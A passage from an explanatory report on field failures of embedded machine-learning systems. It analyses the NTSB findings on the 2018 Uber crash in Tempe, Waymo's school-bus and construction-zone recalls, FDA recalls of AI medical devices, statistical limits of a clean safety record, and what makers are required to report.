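These studies support the third claim only indirectly. Azizi and colleagues show that fingerprints go out of date, but not that embedded models cause this. Andrews and colleagues show that monitors can detect many updates, though the updates they discuss in detail are to plugs and bulbs. Qiu and colleagues and Hao and colleagues show that information from the model can reveal faults and drift, but neither group tested whether it helps a security monitor recognise attacks. None of the four studies compares monitors with and without information about the model on the same devices and attacks.

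A manufacturer could make such a comparison fairly easily. It could put 60 identical cameras in front of screens showing the same street recordings. Twenty would receive a new person detector, 20 would receive an update that changes other software but not the model, and 20 would receive no update. The researchers would then launch the same attacks on some cameras in each group.

One monitor would receive only the network traffic, and the other would also receive the model version and a log of detections. Researchers would set both to the same false-alarm rate before the updates. If the claim is right, the traffic-only monitor should get worse mainly on the cameras with the new detector, by raising more false alarms or missing more attacks, while the other monitor should change little. If the traffic-only monitor got equally worse after both kinds of update, it would need information about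 software changes in general, and there would be no reason to single out the embedded model.

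## Records from use: crash investigations, recalls and incident reports

Outside monitors rarely see a model's outputs, but after a serious accident, crash investigators can sometimes find them in the device's internal logs and trace an error from the sensors to the brakes. Recall files usually contain less detail about any one event, but they can cover thousands of devices running the same software.

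### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's automated driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's data from Uber, and its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the seconds before the impact.

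The system combined data from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, about 107 metres ahead, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

The system used the classification to predict where an object would go. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An object in the class "other" had no expected direction, so the system treated it as standing still. The system also used an object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions, but ignored that history whenever the object's class changed.

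| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
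| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was crossing from left to right, and a few consecutive positions would have shown this. Because the software kept restarting its tracking of her movement, it predicted either a stationary object or one travelling beside the car. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

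The changing classes were so harmful because of a separate design decision, the rule about tracking history. If the software had kept her earlier positions, it might have predicted the crossing despite the wrong classes. Even a correct classification might not have helped immediately, because the software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only by tracking that person continuously as a pedestrian.

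### The last 1.2 seconds

Uber had also limited the system's braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared and a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) of 5 metres per second cubed. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

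After the delay, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows how much these rules mattered. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and was about 22 metres from the woman. Even if it had reached full permitted braking instantly, it would have needed

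v² / 2a = 19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres

to stop. The system could not have avoided her by braking within its limits, but it could have hit her at a lower speed. If braking had started at once and built up as fast as the jerk limit allowed, the impact speed would have been about 35 mph. Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. These figures ignore any lag in the brakes. They suggest that removing only the delay would have made a modest difference, and that the car needed to recognise the danger earlier.

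### Other software, the operator and the company

The Volvo's factory-fitted safety system could also detect pedestrians and brake automatically. Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise commands from both systems. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. With the factory system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a British testing organisation, Thatcham Research, also staged the crash on a closed course with a dummy. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

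The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The operator looked down about six seconds before impact and back up about one second before. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one the previous autumn. It had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. The NTSB also cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and become less likely to notice a failure as failures become rarer. Uber relied on its operators to catch the software's failures, so this safeguard would probably have weakened as the software improved.

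The official probable cause is the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. The contributing factors include Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the woman's decision to cross while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. In its findings, the NTSB describes the classification problem as a limitation whose risk Uber should have managed. Someone searching a crash database by probable cause would therefore find a distracted driver and might never learn about the classifier.

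Nobody can sensibly assign the classifier a percentage of the blame. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death, as would the Volvo's own brakes, and better path prediction might have too. If each failure got full blame whenever fixing it would have prevented the death, the shares would add up to more than 100%.

Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber had changed the path prediction and the emergency braking, and classification had also improved, so the simulation does not show which change was enough.

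### A release that changed a fleet

Investigators in Tempe studied one car in great detail, whereas a 2025 software release changed how thousands of Waymo's driverless taxis behaved near school buses. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. Some of the taxis stopped or slowed down, then drove on too early.

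Waymo explained why in a recall filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the bus, so the car moved on to get out of the way.

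The feature had not changed, so the failure shows that a new prediction method can break an older part of the software that had worked well. Engineers who tested only the predictions might even have found an improvement. The filing does not state whether the prediction method is a trained model, so it is stronger evidence about software updates in general than about embedded models.

Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September. Its cars received 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, but had no related collisions. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, before filing the recall on 10 December. The update made staying stopped for a school bus a higher priority than keeping out of another vehicle's way.

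American schools reopen in August and September, so the cars would have met more school buses just as they received the new software. A count of violations cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of meeting more buses. Waymo could separate them by running the old and new software on the same recordings, and it maintains that the behaviour appeared only with the August release.

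The case also bears on whether monitors need information about what happens inside a device. Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the number of its cars passing school buses and identified the cause in October. When NHTSA opened its own evaluation that month, its summary listed a single incident, which came from a media report. Waymo could connect its cars' actions to their internal calculations, while NHTSA had little more than that report, although the two investigations are not a controlled comparison.

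### After the fix

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. Waymo believed that its updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a later incident with a different cause, involving a Waymo car and a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

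In Tempe a person failed to correct the software, while in Austin a person gave the software a wrong answer after it had stopped the car. A record that listed only "passed a stopped school bus" would group the Austin incident with the failures caused by the August release. The software still deserves some scrutiny, because its designers let one remote answer override its decision to keep waiting.

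More incidents followed, including one on 25 March (Talk 1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*). In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query to assess whether the remedy was adequate. According to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update.

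That does not prove the fix failed, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months, whereas the period after the fix includes about nine months of school. If there were 12 incidents in the first period and 18 in the second, 60% would have happened after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen from six to two. The number of cars and the effort schools put into finding violations may also have changed.

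The real totals could settle part of this question, but NHTSA's filing marks them as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March. This does not establish that the violations stopped, because a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices it and issues a ticket.

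### Later recalls

Waymo's later filings describe failures at other points between sensing and acting. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports that seven of its cars drove between cones into closed motorway lanes around San Francisco on 18 May 2026. In April, six cars in Phoenix had driven past signs closing the ramps to motorway construction zones, five of them on the same day, which is unsurprising for cars that share software.

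The filing gives the cause as wrongly prioritising other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". These two faults need different remedies. Waymo changed both how the cars prioritise hazards and how they recognise construction zones, and also made them slow down when they detect a possible construction zone. In June it installed the update on the recalled vehicles, up to 3,871 of them. If the failures stop, the public record will not show which change was responsible.

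NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that might detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down, but not stop. The main problem was the cars' response to floods rather than their recognition of them. A closed-loop test would be more likely to reveal this failure than a test of the flood detector alone, which the detector could pass with a perfect score.

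Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its whole fleet in July 2026 after one of its vehicles apparently drove into an emergency scene hidden by smoke (Barmann, 2026, *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire Scene*). A single event can justify a recall because every vehicle with the same software might respond in the same way, but it isn't enough to estimate how often that would happen.

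### Recalls of medical devices

Recall records cover many more medical devices than driverless cars, but they give less detail about how each product failed. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had cleared and linked 60 of them (6.3%) to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delays or loss of function.

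An AI-enabled device can produce a wrong measurement because of its model, a badly calibrated sensor or a mistake in the code that displays the result, so the 182 recalls can't all be assumed to be model failures. To separate the causes, researchers would need each manufacturer's technical investigation, just as the NTSB needed Uber's logs.

A similar count, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found recalls for 43 of 903 devices (4.8%), with a median time from approval to recall of 1.2 years. Both figures would probably be higher over the devices' whole lives, because many had only recently reached the market and could still be recalled.

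Only 13 of the 43 recalled devices had reported clinical performance studies, which test how well a device works on patients or their data. The cohort study *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* also found that devices missing information about such studies had a higher risk of recall. This may be because testing finds faults before release, but companies that publish good studies may also be more careful in other ways. Requiring a study from a careless company might therefore help less than the association suggests.

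Heavy use can also lead to more recalls. If one device reads a million scans a year and another reads a thousand, doctors have many more chances to notice a fault in the first, even if both are equally accurate. Lee and colleagues examined whether recalls were more common among publicly traded manufacturers. Any such difference could partly reflect how widely hospitals use these companies' products.

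Evidence of how AI medical devices perform in use remains scarce. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that the FDA's most common route to market requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to an existing one, but does not require a prospective trial of whether patients benefit. A device may therefore have no recalls because it is reliable or because its users cannot recognise its mistakes. If a model and the radiologist both miss a small tumour, the error may never be reported.

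### Missing events and unknown exposure

Incident records can prove that a model's error can cause harm in a particular way. The Tempe crash, for example, showed that a wrong classification can affect a car's braking. Estimating how often this happens is much harder, because the records omit many events.

Incident records depend partly on how closely vehicles are monitored. The school bus in Austin had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms. A district without such cameras might record no violations even if just as many occurred. The Austin district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars and Atlanta's schools recorded six, but these figures do not show that the cars drove worse in Austin.

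The counts also depend on what is counted, so they could all be correct even though they differ. Waymo's recall filing lists 12 citations across all cities up to mid-November 2025. The Austin district's 19 violations cover a different period and may not all have led to tickets. Bot Mutiny reports that NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from Austin.

Calculating a citation rate also requires the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars met, which the company's recall filing does not give. The 12 citations would amount to a rate of 1% if the cars met 1,200 stopped buses over the same period, but 0.01% if they met 120,000.

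A crash does not prove that a model made a mistake. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the car had been travelling at 17 mph and braked before the collision. To judge the software, investigators have to work out when the child became visible and how quickly a good driver would have reacted.

### When nothing has gone wrong

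A clean record can look more reassuring than it is. Suppose each trial has the same small probability p of an event, and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no events in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no failures in 300 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%.

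Uber's record before the crash shows that a clean history can be weak evidence of safety. Its test cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, and the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that the NTSB lists for Uber's cars in automated mode include no collision with a pedestrian. Even if the cars drove the whole route automatically every time, the upper bound for hitting a pedestrian was still 3/50,000, or about one collision in every 17,000 trips.

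Uber's 560,000 miles without a death would give an upper bound of about 540 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with a rate of about 1.1 for all US traffic in 2018. Uber's record was therefore compatible with a death rate more than 400 times the national one. A fleet would need to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show, at the same level of confidence, that its rate was no higher than 1.1.

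Even this calculation favours Uber. The operators may have prevented collisions by taking over, so the record partly measures their performance. Uber also kept changing the software, and trips with an old version provide limited evidence about a new one. Waymo's cars, for example, had presumably passed many school buses safely before the August 2025 release introduced a fault in how they did this.

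### What makers have to report

Regulators differ in what they require makers to disclose, and each rule captures only some changes in behaviour. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The version that took effect in June 2025 gives them five days to report the most serious crashes and lets them report many minor ones monthly. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anything does not trigger a crash report. This helps explain why NHTSA had only one incident on file, from a media report, when it began to investigate Waymo.

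A recall filing is more informative about behaviour, because the company has to describe the defect and the remedy. But companies file only after they decide that a safety defect exists or a regulator presses them to, so an ordinary update that makes a car brake later or leave less room for cyclists might never lead to a filing.

The FDA can approve changes to a medical device in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which must assess their benefits and risks. A significant change outside the plan may need a new submission. The FDA's guidance recommends telling users about updates through the device's labelling. Manufacturers must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days of learning about them. Neither change control plans nor these reports would reliably reveal drift, which can make a model less accurate without any update or any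 single event that a doctor would recognise as a malfunction.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers machines such as factory robots, but not ordinary road vehicles, and sets requirements for machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". The manufacturer's risk assessment must consider how such a machine might behave as it evolves, and the machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. An independent body must also assess certain safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

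It is less clear how the phrase applies to a frozen model, whose behaviour evolved only during training. The record-keeping rules are more helpful. Machines must log the versions of safety software installed after sale and keep that log for five years, and software-based safety systems must keep data about their safety-related decisions for one year. Investigators could use these records to check whether a robot's behaviour changed on the day it received a new model. But the logs exist to demonstrate compliance when an authority asks, so independent researchers may never see them.
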